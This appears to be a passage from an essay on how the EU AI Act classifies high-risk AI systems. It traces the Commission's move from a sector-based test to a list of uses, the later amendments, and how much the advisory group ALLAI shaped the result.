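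Unlike ALLAI's critique, the Act also sets out a procedure for deciding what to prohibit. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change, and lawmakers have already added to it. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the new prohibitions were due to take effect from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council deliberately avoided banning image generation as such. A general-purpose image generator is banned only if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

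The AI Act's original prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

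## What the AI Act did with the test, and how much ALLAI influenced it

The European Commission dropped the sector-plus-use test when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 6 of the proposal instead set out two ways an AI system could be classified as high-risk, and both are still in the Act.

### Regulated products and listed uses

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. It applies only if the AI system is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Hospital software that recommends drug doses would normally be covered because it is a medical device.

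Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which the Commission grouped into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Commission listed particular uses, such as filtering job applications or scoring exams. A system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Article 6(2).

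Some of these areas resemble the old sectors, but employment and biometrics apply across the whole economy. A retailer's recruitment software, which the White Paper would have covered only as an exception, is now high-risk under the ordinary rule. But healthcare, the first sector the Commission named in 2020, is not one of the eight areas, so medical AI becomes high-risk mainly as a regulated product. The hospital Wi-Fi system in ALLAI's example would probably not be high-risk, because it is neither a medical device nor a listed use.

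Part of the old test survives in Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. As the Commission set out in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use has to fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk has to match or exceed that of the uses already listed:

addition to Annex III = listed area AND sufficiently serious risk

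The Commission's procedure for adding uses to the list has the same form as the sector-plus-use test, but companies only have to read the resulting list. It has the drawback ALLAI identified in 2020. The Commission cannot use this procedure to add a use outside the eight areas, however harmful that use may be. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to review the areas.

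Article 7 also contains the Act's closest equivalent to the EESC's common characteristics. Before adding a use to the list, the Commission has to consider how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes, and how much harm it has caused or could cause. It must also consider whether the people affected can realistically opt out and whether the harm is reversible. These criteria make sense in any sector. If Article 6 had used them to classify systems directly, the Act would have come close to what the EESC recommended, but classification would have been less predictable.

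Parliament tried to loosen this arrangement in its June 2023 negotiating position. It removed the requirement that a new use fall within an existing area, and it counted harm to the environment, democracy and the rule of law alongside harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The adopted Article 7 includes neither change.

### ALLAI's examples under the new rules

The proposal and the Act treat the uses that worried ALLAI and the EESC as follows:

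| Use | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Firing, monitoring and evaluating workers | High-risk | High-risk |
| Targeted advertising | Not high-risk, except for job vacancies | Not high-risk, except for job advertisements and systems intended to influence votes |
| Personalised pricing | Not high-risk | High-risk only in life and health insurance |
| Search engines | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
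| Video recommenders | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Systems intended to influence votes | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The AI Act matches the EESC's requests most closely on employment. The EESC had asked the Commission to treat firing and worker evaluation like recruitment, and the Act's Annex III puts all three in the same area.

Parliament and the Council then added an exemption, Article 6(3), for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. It covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decisions, and preparatory work. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives document classification and the reorganisation of information as examples from the Commission's draft guidance.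 The exemption serves much the same purpose as the White Paper's use criterion, which excluded a hospital's appointment system from the rules.

According to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk, and so cannot use the exemption, if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their performance or behaviour. This excludes software that gives each warehouse worker a productivity score. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on sale.

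Video recommenders profile their users too, but this doesn't make them high-risk, because the rule on profiling applies only to systems that Annex III already lists. A system that profiles people to choose which job advertisements they see is high-risk, but one that selects political videos in the same way usually is not. Nannini's *From Categorical to Contextual* describes a "profiling paradox" in the Act and argues that its binary classification may be poorly suited to the varied forms of algorithmic influence.

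#### Elections and recommender systems

The 2021 proposal included "democratic processes" in the name of the eighth area, but the only use it listed there concerned courts. In *Draft AI Act*, Muller and Dignum asked lawmakers to add uses in elections, voting and content moderation. Parliament's 2023 position similarly added AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. Only the first addition survived the negotiations with the Council.

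EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) quotes the surviving entry, which covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" elections. The entry leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. A system that writes a different political message for each voter would be high-risk.

The word "intended" makes it hard to apply the rules to Muller's Facebook example. A news feed may spread fabricated videos before an election because they keep people reading, and so influence votes even though its maker did not intend it for that purpose. In *AIA in-depth #3a*, its paper on the proposal's high-risk rules, ALLAI asked lawmakers to consider a system's "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as its intended purpose. This might have brought the news feed within the rules, but companies would have argued about what they should have foreseen.

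The gap also exists in practice. For its 2026 report, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. A significant number involved political disinformation, which belongs to the eighth area but does not clearly match a listed use. The incidents come from a database that draws mostly on media coverage from around the world, so they cannot show how common the problem is in Europe. The Commission also noted that other rules already apply, including the Act's duty to disclose deepfakes and a separate regulation on political advertising.

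Of these other laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most important for ALLAI's examples. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, four months before the AI Act. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess the systemic risks created by their services and algorithms, including risks to public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They may have to test and change their recommender systems.

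The DSA thus deals with harm to society that has no identifiable victim, which the White Paper's use criterion handled badly. It also uses a threshold that a company can measure. But it does not require an outside body to approve an algorithm before launch, and these duties do not apply to an advertising technology firm that runs no large platform. The Commission may have left search engines and recommenders out of Annex III because there was a separate law for large platforms.

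#### Chatbots and general-purpose models

Therapy chatbots are an example of the "window" that the EESC warned about. EU law on medical devices will probably apply to a chatbot offered to treat depression, but may not apply to a similar one offered as a "wellbeing" tool. One member state asked the European Commission whether such chatbots should be classed as high-risk. The Commission replied that most of those outside medical device law matched no use in Annex III. It noted that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and its transparency rules might still apply, and decided to monitor the products before proposing any change.

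General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single sector or use to classify, because the same model can suggest recipes, rank job applicants and write campaign messages. Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter for these models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the chapter regulates them according to their capabilities. A recruitment tool built on such a model is still high-risk under Annex III.

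### The high-risk rules in 2026

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have separate parts on general principles, regulated products and Annex III, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The software company Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

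The guidelines have to provide some of the certainty that the Commission once expected from its list of sectors. A company can easily tell that it uses AI in employment, but it is harder to tell whether a tool that summarises interviews "evaluates" candidates or only helps a person evaluate them.

The 2026 amendments gave companies longer to work this out by postponing the main high-risk duties until at least December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but according to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Act classifies as high-risk some uses that ALLAI and the EESC wanted included, whoever deserves the credit, but because of the delay the main duties do not yet apply to them.

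The idea of regulating AI by sector has meanwhile returned to the debate in another form. In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Hacker, Kilian and Costas recommend moving "toward a more sectoral approach". Part of their proposal is to extend the method the Act uses for cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I, its list of product laws. For these products, lawmakers are to build the Act's high-risk requirements into the rules for each industry. Makers of medical devices and other products in Section A have to meet the requirements directly.

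The 2026 amendments took a step in this direction. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must now specify which of the Act's duties it may limit for some AI systems in regulated products, and under what conditions. Such changes are meant to spare manufacturers from overlapping requirements.

ALLAI had opposed this kind of exception. In *AIA* (2022), their evidence to the German parliament, Muller and Schöppl criticised the "selective sectoral approach" to cars, aviation, shipping and railways. They warned that AI used for airport surveillance, or to hire and fire aviation staff, would stay outside the Act until lawmakers amended the aviation rules. Their warning was probably too broad, at least for hiring, because the exclusion concerned products and their safety components, and an airline's recruitment software is normally neither. But their concern about delay was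 reasonable, since a requirement that depends on amending another law may take years to arrive.

### ALLAI's verdict on the proposal

ALLAI responded to the proposal on the day it came out with a press release, *EU's AI Regulation* (2021). It welcomed the plan and wrote that most of ALLAI's recommendations had found their way into the proposal "in one way or another". The claim covers several years of work in "various roles and positions", which would include the expert group and the EESC. ALLAI also complained of "backdoors", exceptions and caveats, and Dignum repeated the criticism that the Commission looked for bias mainly in data. ALLAI did not mention the sector-plus-use test or its removal in the press release.

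ALLAI's later comments were more critical of the classification. In *AIA in-depth #3a*, it applied its 2020 argument to Article 7, objecting that the Commission could add high-risk uses only in "pre-determined domains", which would make the law less able to cope with new ones. ALLAI also wanted content moderation in "democracy-critical processes" added to the list, and asked lawmakers to clarify which private services counted as essential. Respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation on the high-risk rules raised a similar concern about essential services, complaining that Annex III did not clearly cover tenant screening or access to telecoms and utilities.

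The EESC's opinion on the proposal, which Muller also drafted and the committee adopted in September 2021, warned that a list of high-risk uses could make heavily criticised kinds of AI seem normal. In 2020 ALLAI had worried about systems that escaped the high-risk label, and now it also worried about what the label would permit. Muller and Schöppl explained a year later that a high-risk system may go on sale once it meets the requirements, but good data and human oversight do not necessarily make it harmless or useful. ALLAI therefore wanted to ban some listed uses outright, including certain AI decisions on hiring and dismissal.

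### The evidence of influence

The timing is consistent with ALLAI having influenced the Commission, which dropped the sector criterion fourteen months after ALLAI first criticised it and nine months after the EESC did. Muller also had unusually good access to the people writing the rules, through the expert group and the EESC. Muller and Schöppl describe ALLAI as advising EU policymakers directly.

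The events of July 2020 are harder to interpret. On 23 July, a week after the EESC's vote, the Commission published the outline in which it wrote that high-risk AI "could be otherwise defined". Officials had therefore begun to consider alternatives before ALLAI sent its feedback in September. They had probably also drafted most of the outline before the EESC voted, although ALLAI's February analysis was already public and Muller's draft opinion had passed its first vote in June.

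The European Commission also sent the EESC a formal follow-up to its opinion. Such replies are routine, and a reply is evidence that the Commission considered a recommendation, not that the recommendation changed its mind. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, gives the expert group a prominent place in the preparatory work, but only three of that group's 52 members were founders of ALLAI.

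The Commission's consultation drew more than 1,250 contributions, according to Wahl's *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (2020). The Scottish Government and the Open Society European Policy Institute, among others, criticised the definition of high risk on similar grounds, so the Commission would have encountered the objection even without ALLAI.

Wahl also reports that 42.5% of respondents wanted to limit new rules to high-risk AI, while 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. Neither figure measures opposition to the sector criterion. ALLAI wanted to spare most AI from strict rules but disagreed about how to identify the rest, whereas a sceptic might have wanted mandatory rules for every system. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission reported that most respondents favoured a risk-based law that identified risks sector by sector and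 case by case, so they were not asking it to disregard sectors.

Other EU institutions also made demands. In October 2020 the national leaders in the European Council asked for a clear determination of which AI applications were high-risk, which a list of uses provides better than a set of general characteristics. That month, Parliament adopted its own draft law, with one list of high-risk sectors and another of high-risk uses, which included electoral processes and political campaigns. The European Commission said its proposal took Parliament's resolution into account.

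The best evidence that ALLAI had a decisive influence would be the adoption of an idea that few others were promoting. Its objection to the sector criterion was not unusual enough to qualify, and trade unions would have sought protection against unfair dismissal by software anyway. Its idea of common characteristics that apply in any sector was more distinctive, but the Commission did not use them to classify AI. The Commission instead chose a list of specific uses, which was closer to what the trade association CCIA had requested.
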